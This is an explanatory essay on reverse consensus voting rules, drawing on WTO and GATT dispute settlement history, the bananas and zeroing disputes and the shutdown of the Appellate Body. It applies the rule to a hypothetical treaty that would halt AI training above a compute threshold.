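# Reverse consensus rules and a halt on AI scaling

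## What is a reverse consensus rule?

A reverse consensus rule is a voting rule under which a recommendation takes effect unless all members of a group agree to reject it. Some lawyers call it negative consensus. Its best-known user is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members adopt rulings in trade disputes this way. For most other decisions, the WTO, like many international bodies, lets a single objection block a proposal. Reverse consensus could also govern a halt on training ever larger AI systems. An expert body would recommend the halt, which would stand unless every state voted to override it.

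In a simple example, three countries, A, B and C, share a fishing ground, and their scientific panel recommends a limit on the catch. A supports the limit, while B and C oppose it. Whether the limit is adopted depends on the voting rule. The table gives the result under four rules, first with these votes and then with C abstaining. A majority in this example means two of the three members, so an abstention adds to neither side.

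| Rule | The limit takes effect if | A supports, B and C oppose | A supports, B opposes, C abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consensus | no member objects | Fails | Fails |
| Majority vote | at least two members vote for it | Fails | Fails |
| Reverse majority | fewer than two members vote to reject it | Fails | Takes effect |
| Reverse consensus | at least one member does not reject it | Takes effect | Takes effect |

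If B and C both oppose the limit, it takes effect only under reverse consensus. If C abstains, the side that has to collect two votes loses, so the limit fails under majority rule, where A needs a second vote to pass it, and takes effect under reverse majority, where B needs a second vote to reject it.

This gap has appeared in European Union votes on genetically modified organisms. Member governments decide by qualified majority, which takes 55 percent of the member states representing 65 percent of the population. In a proposal to amend the procedure, the European Commission noted that no such majority had ever formed for or against a draft authorisation. With the same votes, every draft would therefore have failed under a rule that required a qualified majority to approve it, and passed under a rule that required one to reject it.

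Let *n* be the number of members and *r* the number that vote to reject a recommended measure. Under reverse consensus, the measure stands if *r* is smaller than *n*, meaning that at least one member does not vote to reject it. Under a reverse majority, it falls once *r* reaches a stated number smaller than *n*. Ordinary consensus differs from reverse consensus only in the number of rejections needed to defeat the measure, which is one instead of *n*.

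Reverse consensus therefore moves the veto from the members who oppose a measure to the members who favour it. Under ordinary consensus, either B or C can block the catch limit alone, but under reverse consensus, A alone can keep it even if both B and C object. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (Palmeter and Mavroidis, 2012) describes the same reversal in trade law, where a dissatisfied party could once block a ruling and now needs a consensus against it.

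*In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) gives an example of how a single member can block a decision under the ordinary consensus rule. In February 2024, 126 WTO members asked to add an investment agreement to the organisation's body of law. The agreement would have bound only the countries that joined it. India blocked the request, partly because it wanted older negotiating issues dealt with first. If the members had been deciding on a recommendation under reverse consensus, the support of one member would have been enough to adopt it.

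Many smaller countries still want to keep the ordinary veto. Van den Bossche reports that in a debate in May 2024, the African Group and the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states called the consensus principle "non-negotiable", because it protects the poorest and most vulnerable members from the powerful ones. Reverse consensus also treats members equally on paper, since any member, however small, can save a measure. But a small state that a measure would hurt can no longer stop it alone. It needs every other member, including those that stand to gain, to agree to reject the measure.

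The lone supporter, A, can save only what the panel has recommended. If the panel recommends no catch limit, A has nothing to save, and if it recommends a weak one, A cannot strengthen it. A reverse rule therefore gives much of the power to the panel, commission or agency whose recommendation becomes the default outcome. In the EU, for example, a 2011 package of laws nicknamed the six-pack introduced reverse majority voting among governments on sanctions for states that break the budget rules. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* examines whether the EU treaties allow such voting. Seikel (2016) argues that this apparently technical change shifted the balance of power between the European Commission, which makes the recommendations, and the member states.

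### Silence, abstention and absence

"Unless all members agree to reject it" can mean that every member must vote to reject it, or only that no member objects to rejecting it. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) uses the second sense, stating in a footnote that members have decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects to the proposed decision. A member that abstains, says nothing or stays away therefore counts as agreeing.

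Since the WTO rejects a ruling by consensus, the footnote applies to the rejection too. If someone proposes rejecting a ruling and no member present objects, the ruling is rejected, so a supporter has to attend and object to save it.

Under a rule that "every state votes to override," a measure stands unless each state casts a vote against it. A state that abstains or does not attend therefore keeps the measure in force, whatever it thinks of the measure.

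In the fishing example, suppose that A, the only supporter of the limit, misses the meeting. B and C propose to reject the limit, and neither objects. Under the WTO's definition they have a consensus, and the limit is rejected. If the rule requires a vote from every state, the limit stands, because A has not voted to override it. The gap between the two rules is much wider with the WTO's 166 members. If 100 of them attended a meeting and all wanted to reject a recommendation, they could do so under the WTO's definition. If the rule required every member's vote, they would fail because the 66 absent members had not voted.

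In trade disputes the difference hardly matters, because the country that won the case has a strong reason to attend and object. It matters a good deal when no state has such a reason to defend the measure. A rule that requires every state's vote can keep alive a measure that no government wants, because one state is in the middle of a coup, has no delegation, or does not care. The WTO's version has a different weakness. A supporter must defend the measure openly, which a small country may find hard when the states that want it gone are its main trading partners or its protectors.

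Both versions also need a deadline, because a recommendation has no real default outcome if members can put off the decision indefinitely. Under the WTO text, members must adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation, unless a party appeals or the members reject it by consensus. If no suitable meeting falls within that period, they must hold one.

### Starting, continuing and ending a measure

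The examples so far concern a measure that is not yet in force. Members may also have to decide whether to continue it, and later whether to end it, and they need not use the same rule each time.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) draws on a point by Elinor Ostrom to argue that the effect of any voting rule depends on what happens if the members fail to agree. When states first negotiate a common policy, failure leaves each of them free to set its own, and a state that dislikes the plan can stay out or demand payment for joining. Once the policy exists and states can no longer leave, the policy stays in place if they fail to agree. Under unanimity, it then survives as long as a single member still prefers it.

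Ordinary consensus can produce the same result as a reverse consensus rule. Suppose A, B and C adopted their catch limit years ago by ordinary consensus, with no end date, and B and C have since turned against it. Repeal also takes ordinary consensus, so the limit stays if A objects, even though none of the three ever agreed to a reverse consensus rule. Consensus inherently favours the status quo, as *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization (2005)* points out, and the status quo can be a restriction just as easily as the absence of one.

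Scharpf's main European case is the Common Agricultural Policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above the world market. The subsidies it needed rose from about 6 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany and the United Kingdom, the two large net contributors, could not end the policy by objecting to it, because it stayed in force unless the governments unanimously agreed to change it. But the European Community ran short of money, and the policy's growing budget could not continue without new revenue, which also required unanimous agreement. The other governments now needed the contributors' consent, and in the spring of 1984 the governments accepted quotas on milk production and some other changes.

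Drafters can build in such a moment with a sunset clause, a provision that ends a measure on a set date unless the members renew it. If the fishing agreement had one, and the three countries' views stayed the same, the outcome would depend on the rule for renewal. B could end the limit by objecting if renewal required ordinary consensus, but if the panel recommended renewal and reverse consensus applied, A could extend the limit by refusing to join the rejection.

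The WTO also has different rules for starting and ending retaliation. A country that has won a case and still sees no compliance may ask for permission to retaliate, for example by suspending tariff concessions. The members grant the request unless they decide by consensus to refuse it, so one supporter is enough to start the retaliation. Under the WTO text, retaliation may last only until the other country removes the offending measure or otherwise makes good the harm, or until the two sides settle. No supporter has the right to prolong it after that. The opposite can happen in the UN Security Council. If ending a measure takes a new resolution, any permanent member can keep the measure in place by vetoing that resolution, a power that the legal scholar David Caron named the reverse veto.

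### A halt on AI scaling

Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. A scaling halt is a binding stop on training AI systems above a set limit. The limit is usually a total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and a treaty might set it at 10^25. Computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before a run begins, and because the largest runs need many specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. It is also a rough measure, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems over time.

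Under a reverse consensus rule, an expert body would recommend a halt if it concluded that training above the limit had become too dangerous. The halt would begin unless every state voted within a set period to override the recommendation. A treaty's drafters would still have to settle three things that the phrase "reverse consensus" leaves open.

A reverse consensus rule for a halt needs a body to recommend the halt. This might be a panel of scientists, a permanent technical agency or a commission of government appointees, and its mandate might cover only the decision to halt or also the level of the computation limit. The limit will become outdated, so somebody has to be able to revise it. By Scharpf's argument, if any change needs unanimity, a limit that no longer fits its purpose stays in place for as long as one state prefers it to the proposed replacement.

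They also have to decide who may override: every state in the world, every party to the treaty, or only the few countries whose companies train the largest models. If an override requires every vote, adding a state can only make it harder. Suppose each state would vote for an override with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. Five states would then all vote for it about 95 percent of the time, and 193 states, the full membership of the United Nations, about 14 percent of the time. Governments do not vote independently, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that the number of states that must agree can matter as much as what the states want.

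Under a reverse consensus rule, a recommended halt starts if nobody acts. The treaty must also settle what happens if nobody acts once the halt is in force. The halt could continue indefinitely or end on a sunset date. A treaty might let the halt lapse after a year unless the expert body recommends it again, so supporters would need a new recommendation every year. Or it might keep the halt in force until every state votes to lift it, which would let a single state prolong it indefinitely, even after the expert body had changed its mind.

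## Why did trading states give up the power to block rulings?

Before the WTO opened in 1995, states settled trade disputes by ordinary consensus under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty on tariffs and other trade barriers that took effect in 1948. A state that lost a case could block the ruling against it. GATT's founders expected a larger International Trade Organization to absorb the treaty, but that organization never came into being because the United States failed to ratify its charter. GATT's members therefore had to improvise a way of handling disputes. They used panels, small groups of trade officials from neutral countries who heard a complaint and wrote a report on it. The report became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus.

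Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, describes how the consensus requirement let a defendant veto the creation of a panel, the adoption of its ruling, and the winner's request to retaliate if the defendant ignored the ruling. In practice, most defendants let the process run, and most losers changed their policies.

### How often losers blocked rulings, and how often they obeyed

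The fullest count of blocked rulings is in the WTO's *GATT disputes*, which the organisation's secretariat compiled from its archives in 2018. It lists 316 disputes, which produced 136 reports. The members adopted 96 of these, or 71 percent. The losing state blocked 28, about one in five. Nine more never came up for adoption, and the members "took note" of two others without adopting them. The United States and the European Community disagreed about whether the members had adopted the remaining report. The figure of 28 probably understates the veto's effect, because members sometimes kept a report off the agenda when they knew it would fail, as Lamp (2025) notes in *Arrested norm development*.

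A loser could also block a report and still comply with it, so compliance has to be counted separately. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, traced all 207 complaints they could identify between 1948 and 1989. Panels or the full membership ruled on 88 of them and upheld the complaint in 68. The study established the outcome in 67 of those 68 cases. In 60, or 90 percent, the complaining state got at least part of what it wanted. In response to the ruling, the loser fully removed the offending measure in 37 cases and partly corrected it in 15. In the other eight, the measure disappeared for unrelated reasons, such as its expiry.

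The rate fell over time. Before 1980, every ruling with a known result led to at least a partial correction. In the 1980s, 33 of 40 did. Hudec and colleagues also found nine valid complaints that states had abandoned because they expected to get nowhere, seven of them from the 1980s. If these are counted along with the complaints that defendants settled or conceded, the success rate is 88 percent for the whole period and 81 percent for the 1980s. The early record was also somewhat artificial, because the officials who ran the system were careful to pick cases they could win.

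Scholars disagree about how much damage the veto did. Lamp writes that it made the system increasingly dysfunctional during the 1980s. Hudec thinks it did little damage before 1990 and points out that governments kept bringing more cases, on more sensitive subjects. The compliance figures fit Hudec's view better, although they omit complaints that governments never filed because they expected a veto.

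According to Hudec, governments obeyed rulings they could have vetoed because they wanted a working set of rules, including rules that restrained themselves. Other members expected a loser to comply once they agreed that the ruling was correct, even if the loser had blocked its adoption. Losing could also help a government that wanted to drop a trade barrier, since it could tell an angry industry at home that GATT law left no choice. Fear of retaliation had little to do with compliance. GATT's members authorised retaliation only once, for the Netherlands against the United States in the 1950s, and the Dutch never used the permission.

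A state that lost a case could still block the ruling for years. In the 1970s a panel ruled against a US tax break for exporters known as DISC, and the United States blocked the report for four years. France, Belgium and the Netherlands had lost related cases about their own tax rules, and they blocked those reports for just as long. In 1981 the members adopted all four reports, but with an understanding that in effect reversed the findings against the three European states. The United States later replaced its law with one that left much of the problem in place, and in 1997 the European Community filed a complaint about the replacement at the WTO.

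### What panels wrote when the loser had to agree

The veto also affected panels before anyone used it, because a panel that needed the loser's acceptance had a reason to write a report the loser could tolerate, even if the law supported a different ruling. But Adinolfi (2019), in *Procedural rules in WTO dispute settlement*, reports that negotiators in the 1980s commonly believed consensus helped compliance, because a loser that had accepted a report was more likely to carry it out.

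Hudec describes the language of early GATT reports as vague, but says that governments understood the rulings implied in them because the officials involved had worked together since the 1940s and knew what the treaty was supposed to mean. Later panels were blunter. Up to 1979, 68 percent of rulings upheld the complaint, and in the 1980s 85 percent did. Hudec and colleagues compare two decisions about Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930, which the United States used against imports that infringed American patents. In the early 1980s, a panel found no violation, and they give its decision as an example of avoiding a direct finding. In 1989, another panel found that the law broke GATT rules.

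However, the loser had a veto in both periods, so the veto alone cannot explain why the early panels were vague. By the late 1970s GATT had more than 80 members. Most of their officials had not taken part in the original talks, and politicians at home were paying closer attention. After several poorly reasoned reports embarrassed the organisation, its secretariat hired lawyers to help the panels, and the reports became longer and more legal in style. So panels could write direct rulings under a veto, but more of those rulings failed.

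### The negotiation, 1986 to 1994

In September 1986, trade ministers met at Punta del Este in Uruguay and opened the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that eventually created the WTO. Their instructions on disputes were only to improve the existing procedure, and nobody proposed a world trade court.

In a paper of March 1988, which Lamp quotes, the European Community conceded that the loser's veto might seem "illogical", since it made a state "both judge and jury in its own case". But it called removing the veto "equally illogical", because a panel report both settles a dispute between two states and interprets a treaty that binds every state that signed it. If a panel decides in a case about steel that a certain kind of loan counts as a subsidy, a government that makes such loans may come under an obligation it never knowingly accepted, and the veto protected it against that.

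Consensus was already under strain at an earlier stage of the process. In June 1988 the United States asked for a panel on the Community's treatment of soybean imports. The Community agreed, but France, a member state, objected in its own name. Raghavan (1988) reported in *U.S.-EEC Soyabean Dispute for GATT Panel* that the chairman, Amir Jamal of Tanzania, ignored the objection and announced a consensus. GATT's head, Arthur Dunkel, told the meeting that this followed years of practice.

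By October 1988, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1988), negotiators expected to take up the veto on rulings only after the ministers' meeting in Montreal that December. At Montreal, Hudec writes, governments again declined to give up the veto. The general feeling was that the system worked better when defendants took part voluntarily, and that forcing rulings on governments that were not ready for them would do little good. Still, the ministers' text from the GATT meeting listed the paragraph on adopting reports among the issues for further work.

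The members approved the other changes on 12 April 1989, on trial until the end of the Round. Their decision required them to create a panel by the second meeting at which a request was on the agenda, "unless at that meeting the Council decides otherwise". The Council, GATT's regular decision-making body, normally acted by consensus, so this was already a reverse consensus rule, but it covered only the creation of a panel, which put nobody under a new obligation. The decision also gave panels six months to report, or nine at most, and set a limit of 15 months from the first request for talks to a decision on the report. Members would still adopt reports by consensus, but were to avoid delay.

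That left the problem of adoption, which had several possible solutions. GATT's text already allowed decisions by majority vote, with one vote per member, and the 1989 decision expressly preserved those provisions. But members had long avoided voting on panel reports, and the largest traders had little reason to let a majority of smaller states decide their cases. Another idea, known as "consensus minus two", would have kept ordinary consensus but excluded the two states in the dispute. The loser could then no longer block a ruling by itself, but it could still ask a friendly state to do so, and a third country with a similar policy might object without being asked.

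Reverse consensus closed that gap, because an ally's objection has no effect as long as the winner supports the ruling. The members wrote the rule into the WTO's dispute procedure in 1994, giving up their individual vetoes when they sit as the body that handles disputes. They answered the Community's concern about interpretation separately, in the agreement that set up the organisation. Under that agreement, the members kept the exclusive authority to adopt interpretations of the treaties, which they exercise through the General Council or Ministerial Conference.

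This second power turned out to be hard to use. Lamp notes that a draft of December 1991 would have allowed interpretations by ordinary majority vote, whereas the final text requires three quarters of the members, after a recommendation from one of the WTO's councils. Andrew Stoler, a senior US negotiator at the time, told Lamp that the United States and some of its allies wanted the provision to be unusable because they feared that developing countries would use votes to undo what had just been agreed. Members adopted no interpretations under the provision in the 30 years after 1995.

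### What the states traded

Governments refused to give up the veto in December 1988, but within a year they had agreed on the main elements of a system without it. Hudec attributes the change to a threat from the United States. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 authorized the US government to penalize countries that it judged had broken trade agreements or treated American trade unreasonably. In 1988 Congress greatly expanded the law, adding procedures such as "Super 301". Other GATT members called a special session to protest. The United States replied that it needed such a law because GATT's procedure was slow and weak, citing the loser's veto in particular.

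The other governments then offered to accept a stricter procedure without the veto if the United States would stop imposing penalties on its own authority. The resulting Article 23 of the 1994 text bars a member from deciding for itself that another has broken the rules, and from retaliating without authorisation. But the United States would not guarantee that it would never use Section 301 penalties, and it kept the part of the law that lets American companies bring complaints to their own government. It later suggested that Article 23 amounted to a promise to concede that unilateral penalties were illegal.

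Hudec thinks governments gave up the veto because a breakdown seemed almost certain if the United States used its new law, and they preferred the later risk that members would defy a system too strict for them to accept. He does not think they had become more willing to obey rulings. He had served on several trade panels and relies partly on off-the-record conversations, so documents cannot confirm all of his account. The dates support it, but the Montreal text had already left the veto open for negotiation, which suggests that Section 301 did more to speed up the change than to introduce the idea.

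Governments also wanted protection against bad rulings. A loser could block a report with legal errors under the old system, but reverse consensus would make it binding, and many delegations already thought poorly of the panels' work. From 1989, as Adinolfi recounts, negotiators discussed adding an appeals stage, with the European Community, the United States and Canada among its main supporters. They wanted a small group of eminent people to hear exceptional cases quickly and consider only questions of law. Opponents warned that losers would appeal almost every case. Some delegations also objected to automatic adoption of the appeal reports, because members would then have no say over which rulings became precedents.

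The negotiators went ahead with both. They created an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom would hear each appeal. It could uphold, modify or reverse a panel's legal findings, and reverse consensus would apply to its reports too.

Governments had agreed on the new system by the end of 1990, but it did not start until 1995, and in the meantime governments that lost cases used the old veto freely. The WTO's *GATT disputes* counts 27 reports issued in GATT's final years, from 1990 to 1995, of which 16 were not adopted. Hudec's provisional figures show a smaller share, with 12 of the last 29 rulings not adopted, but six of those were among the last nine. Hudec compares this to a smoker enjoying one last pack of cigarettes. Before 1990, a government that vetoed a ruling weakened a procedure that it would want to use itself. Once a replacement was on the way, a veto did it little harm.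 If that explanation is right, losing governments had held back in earlier decades because they had a stake in the system's future.

### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's 1994 text applies reverse consensus to four decisions, each with a deadline.

| Decision | Article | Deadline | In the bananas dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a panel | 6.1 | The second meeting with the request on the agenda | 8 May 1996, at the second meeting |
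| Adopt the panel's report | 16.4 | 60 days after circulation, unless a party appeals | The European Community appealed |
| Adopt the appeal report | 17.14 | 30 days after circulation | 25 September 1997, after 16 days |
| Authorise retaliation | 22.6 | 30 days after the time for compliance runs out, or later if arbitrators must check the amount | 19 April 1999, after arbitration |

A dispute begins with talks between the two governments. If these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel 60 days after its request for talks. The defendant can delay the panel by only one meeting. It also cannot stall by rejecting every candidate for the panel, because after 20 days either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose the members.

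The panel has six months to give its report to the parties, and the report must reach all members within nine months of the panel's creation. Members then get at least 20 days to read the report before they consider it. If a party appeals, members can't adopt the report until the Appellate Body has finished, which it must do within 60 days, or 90 at most. When the members adopt an appeal report, the parties must accept it unconditionally.

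The losing state must announce within 30 days of adoption what it intends to do. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period" to do so. If the two sides cannot agree on the length of that period, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline. If the period ends without compliance and the two sides do not agree on compensation within 20 days, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the loser thinks the winner has asked for too much, arbitrators settle the amount, and neither side can appeal.

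For most decisions that one side could hold up by refusing to agree, the drafters therefore named someone else to decide. The exception was the appointment of Appellate Body judges. Members appoint them by ordinary consensus, and the text has no fallback if a member objects, which later let the United States shut down the appeals stage. The old rule also survives for one rare type of complaint, in which a state claims harm from a general "situation" rather than a particular measure. Under Article 26.2, members still adopt reports on these complaints under the 1989 rules, so the losing state can block them.

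### The bananas dispute

The long dispute over bananas began under the old system and continued under the new one. The European Community favoured bananas from former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific over Latin American bananas, many of which US companies sold. Colombia, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Venezuela asked GATT's Director-General to mediate, and when that failed, they asked for a panel. GATT panels ruled against the European import rules in 1993 and 1994. The Community did not accept either report, and the members adopted neither.

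In February 1996 the United States, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico started again at the WTO. They asked for a panel in April, and the members put off the request at one meeting before creating the panel at the next, on 8 May. The panel took just over a year, well beyond the nine-month limit, and in May 1997 it found that the import rules broke several WTO agreements. Under GATT the Community could have blocked this report, as it had blocked the earlier ones, but under the WTO rules it could only appeal, which it did on 11 June. The Appellate Body used its full 90 days and upheld most of the findings. The members adopted both reports on 25 September.

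An arbitrator gave the Community until 1 January 1999 to comply. It wrote new import rules, but the complainants argued that these were no better, and by the end of 1998 the parties were disputing whether the Community had complied at all. The WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (1999) record that members suspended discussion of this in November and resumed it on 15 December at the Community's request. In January 1999 the United States asked permission to retaliate against $520 million of trade a year. The Community objected to the amount, and the arbitrators reduced it to $191.4 million. On 19 April the members authorised retaliation at that level.

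More than three years after the complaint, the Community had still not brought its rules into line. The United States ended its penalties only in 2001, after the two sides settled. Reverse consensus prevented the Community from blocking the ruling or the penalties, but it could not make the Community comply on time.

### Why members do not reject rulings

If the Community had asked the members to reject the bananas report in September 1997, any other member could have saved it by objecting at the meeting. The Community would have had to persuade all of them, including the five states that had just won the case and any banana exporters among the rest.

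If the losing party could satisfy the winners, with better access for their bananas or a concession on some other product, it had no need to seek their consent to reject the report. The parties to a dispute can settle before a panel reports or after the members adopt its ruling, and a settlement needs the agreement of far fewer states than a rejection does. A winner that is happy with the result but dislikes part of the reasoning doesn't need a rejection either, since it can appeal on that point and keep the rest.

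Adinolfi (2019) found no case of members rejecting a report and called the possibility merely speculative. Lamp (2025) still describes a consensus to reject as virtually impossible. The procedure almost guarantees that no report will be rejected, because every report results from a complaint that some state has spent years and a lot of money pursuing.

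## What did automatic adoption change, and how was it blocked after 2019?

In the WTO's first 25 years, no losing state stopped members from adopting a ruling put before them, according to a 2020 report by the Office of the United States Trade Representative. It is harder to tell whether automatic adoption made governments change their trade policies more often.

Governments brought more cases after automatic adoption began in 1995. *The WTO Dispute Settlement System*, an early assessment, counts 185 complaints in the first five years, or 37 a year. GATT had 316 disputes in 47 years, fewer than seven a year. But much else changed in 1995. Pauwelyn (2005) points out in *The Transformation of World Trade* that the WTO also covers services, intellectual property and health rules, and that all but two of its agreements bind every member. Governments therefore had more obligations they could breach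 and more partners who could complain, so the rise in complaints is weak evidence of the voting rule's own effect.

Counting rulings also misses the disputes that governments settle before a panel reports. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Busch and Reinhardt, 2000) examines the course and outcome of more than 600 disputes from 1948 to 1999 and compares the record with the effects Busch and Reinhardt expected from the reforms of 1989 and 1995. It treats a dispute as a negotiation within an institution that cannot enforce its decisions. If a defendant concedes early because of the ruling it expects, a change in how members adopt rulings can affect cases that end without a ruling.

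As a rough illustration, suppose that winning is worth 100 to the complaining state, that panels uphold 80 percent of complaints, and that losing states block one ruling in five and obey the rest. Before the panel reports, the complaint is worth 64, which is 80 percent of 80 percent of 100. If losing states can no longer block rulings and obey them all, it is worth 80. The complainant will then hold out for a better offer, and the defendant has more reason to make one. The number of early settlements might stay the same, even though each contains larger concessions. But if the losing states that would once have blocked a ruling ignore it instead, the complaint is still worth 64, plus whatever the threat of retaliation adds.

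So a fair test would compare the size of concessions in similar disputes before and after 1995, but similar disputes are hard to find. Pauwelyn notes that WTO cases involve more sensitive areas, such as food safety, where governments find it harder to give way. This makes GATT's record look better by comparison, as do the complaints its members never filed, so an unchanged compliance rate could hide a real improvement.

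Governments also comply for reasons unrelated to voting. Bown (2004) starts from the theory that a government may want an outside commitment that forces it to keep its markets open, and examines which consequences of the dispute process make that commitment effective. Adoption alone does little harm to a losing state. It matters largely because the winner needs an adopted ruling before it can ask to retaliate, and that threat is much weaker when the winner is a small economy.

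Many people hoped the new system would help developing countries, which had made little use of GATT's procedure. According to Reinhardt and Busch's study, *Replication data for*, most observers thought that earlier reforms had failed to protect these countries from power politics. Automatic adoption gave a small complainant the same right to a ruling as a large one. But it did not pay for the small complainant's lawyers or make its retaliation effective, and members were still discussing poorer countries' access to the system in November 2026.

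### Rulings that members could not correct

Critics of the WTO system argued that automatic adoption had removed the political check that GATT's veto had placed on the judges. Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative in the first Trump administration, complained that members now hoped to win through lawsuits what they could never get in negotiations. His remark appears in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020).

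Members kept the authority to adopt their own interpretations, but as Lamp explains, this is much harder to use than the old veto. A state that objects to a ruling has to start a separate procedure in one of the WTO's councils and propose an alternative reading, rather than just reject the judges'. It then needs the support of three quarters of the members, or 125 of today's 166, and in practice all of them, because the WTO avoids votes. For most of the organisation's history, only the European Union and South Korea formally proposed interpretations, and neither was responding to a ruling.

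The long dispute over "zeroing" illustrates the obstacle. Many countries charge anti-dumping duties on imports sold below their normal value, usually the price in the exporter's home market. Suppose the normal value is 100, and an exporter sells one item at 90 and another at 110. The average price is 100, so the exporter is not dumping on average. An authority that uses zeroing counts the second sale's dumping margin as zero instead of minus 10, finds an average margin of 5, and charges a duty.

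In March 2001, in a case India brought over bed linen, the Appellate Body ruled against the European Communities' use of zeroing. The European Communities, the United States and Canada had all believed the practice was legal. They would have struggled to overturn the ruling, since India, Brazil and Japan welcomed it, but according to Lamp they did not try. The European Communities accepted the ruling and said it expected other users of zeroing to do the same. In Canada, the ruling reportedly strengthened the lumber exporters, who wanted zeroing to end, against the steel industry. The United States held that it had already made concessions during the Uruguay Round in exchange for the right to use zeroing, and it refused to make more for the same right.

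The ruling had changed the default outcome. Opponents of zeroing no longer had to offer something in return for a ban. Instead, the United States would have had to offer concessions to restore the practice, and any member could refuse. A Canadian negotiator whom Lamp quotes saw no reason to make concessions for "something we already had in our pocket". In 2007 and 2008 the United States proposed an amendment that would have allowed zeroing in all circumstances. The chair of the talks suggested allowing it in some, and a large group of members rejected that too. The wider negotiations then collapsed over agriculture.

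One member's support was therefore enough to adopt the judges' interpretation, but reversing it required every member's consent. Lamp argues that the members' failure to interpret their own treaties contributed as much to the crisis that followed as the judges' overreach did. That seems right about the institution but less so about zeroing, where most of the members who spoke up liked the result. If the whole membership had reviewed the ruling, it would probably have let it stand, and the United States would have been just as dissatisfied.

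### Barfield's blocking minority

The best-known proposal for restoring a check came from Claude Barfield of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. As Pauwelyn recounts it, Barfield thought the system was politically unsustainable because members could rarely agree on new rules, so governments would press the judges to create them. He wanted to offer mediation and voluntary arbitration as real alternatives to litigation, and to let a substantial minority of members set a ruling aside until further negotiations produced a consensus.

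Under this plan, well under half the members could reject a ruling. If the threshold were a quarter, for example, 42 of the 166 members could block a ruling that now takes all 166 to reject.

Hudec (2002), in *Free trade, sovereignty, democracy*, rejected the idea in a passage that Pauwelyn quotes. Hudec was certain that governments would never use such a power objectively and that it would become a political filter for every ruling. The WTO's legal system would end up like a spider's web "that catches only middle-sized flies". A large trading power that loses a case can gather a few dozen allies with favours or threats, which a small country usually cannot do.

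Pauwelyn also expected that panels would shape their reports to get them past the members, as they had under GATT, and that governments would trade votes, each helping to block rulings against the other. The Sutherland Report, which a board of advisers wrote for the WTO's Director-General in 2004, also warned of a return to GATT's problems. Pauwelyn found it ironic that the United States had come to support similar ideas. It had insisted on automatic adoption because other states were blocking rulings, but in 2002, after several defeats of its own, it joined Chile in proposing that members could adopt a ruling in part and leave out findings that the parties disputed.

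A blocking minority would probably not have saved zeroing either. By the time the United States gave up on persuading the judges, the European Union and Canada had changed sides, leaving it with almost no allies.

Pauwelyn preferred to rely on the judges' own caution and on members' control over who became a judge. When members protested in 2000 at the Appellate Body's willingness to accept briefs from outsiders, it stopped using them. Members appointed and reappointed judges by consensus, and Pauwelyn wrote in 2005 that they must keep this control. He also thought the court's strength and the legislature's slowness were connected, because states had accepted binding rulings only while each kept a veto over political decisions. Twelve years later, the United States used its veto over appointments to end the appeals stage.

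### How the appeals stage closed

The United States put pressure on the Appellate Body gradually, as the judges' four-year terms ran out. According to Lamp, it first declined to renominate its own judges, then blocked the reappointment of other countries' judges, and finally blocked the selection of any new ones. In August 2017, two seats were empty and a third was about to be. IELP Blog's *Appellate Body Appointments* (2017) took the US statement at that month's meeting to mean that the US would not help fill any of them until members had discussed its complaints.

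Third World Network reported that some 67 members proposed in 2018 to fill the three seats then vacant. The United States refused. Mexico presented a joint proposal again on 18 December, and the WTO (2020) recorded that members reached no consensus. The United States objected to opening the selection, so there were no candidates and it did not have to object to any.

In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear an appeal. All seven seats are now empty.

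The Japanese trade ministry, METI, lists five US complaints about the Appellate Body. Its judges took longer than 90 days over appeals, and some kept working on cases after their terms had ended. They also gave opinions on questions they did not need to decide, reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws, and expected panels to treat their reports as precedent. In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute* (2019), the United States said that new wording alone would not solve the problem. It wanted members to discuss first why the Appellate Body had felt free to depart from the rules members had already written. Other governments said the United States was failing to take part in the reform talks, which it denied.

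### The argument over late reports

The WTO's text says an appeal shall "in no case" exceed 90 days, and the complaint about this limit also directly threatened automatic adoption. According to USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018), the Appellate Body finished 87 of 101 appeals on time in the first 15 years and got the parties' agreement to run over in the other 14. In at least ten appeals, the parties wrote letters promising to treat the late report as if it had met the deadline.

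In 2011 the Appellate Body stopped asking the parties to agree before it exceeded the 90-day deadline for appeals. From then until mid-2018 the average appeal lasted 149 days, excluding the very large disputes over American and European aircraft. From May 2014, no appeal met the deadline.

Under the 1994 text, an "Appellate Body report" is adopted automatically. At the meeting in September 2019, the United States argued that a document is not an Appellate Body report if it comes out late, or if one of the three people deciding the appeal is no longer a member of the body. WTO members would then need an ordinary consensus to adopt it, and the losing party could block it, as under GATT. By US figures, this reading would have denied automatic adoption to every appeal report between May 2014 and June 2018.

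The United States did not test the argument that day. It joined a consensus to adopt the two late reports on the agenda because neither party objected to either one. It did the same in January 2020 with a report in a dispute between Morocco and Turkey, while calling the report merely an "advisory opinion", according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. argues Appellate Body report not legitimate, but joins consensus for adoption*.

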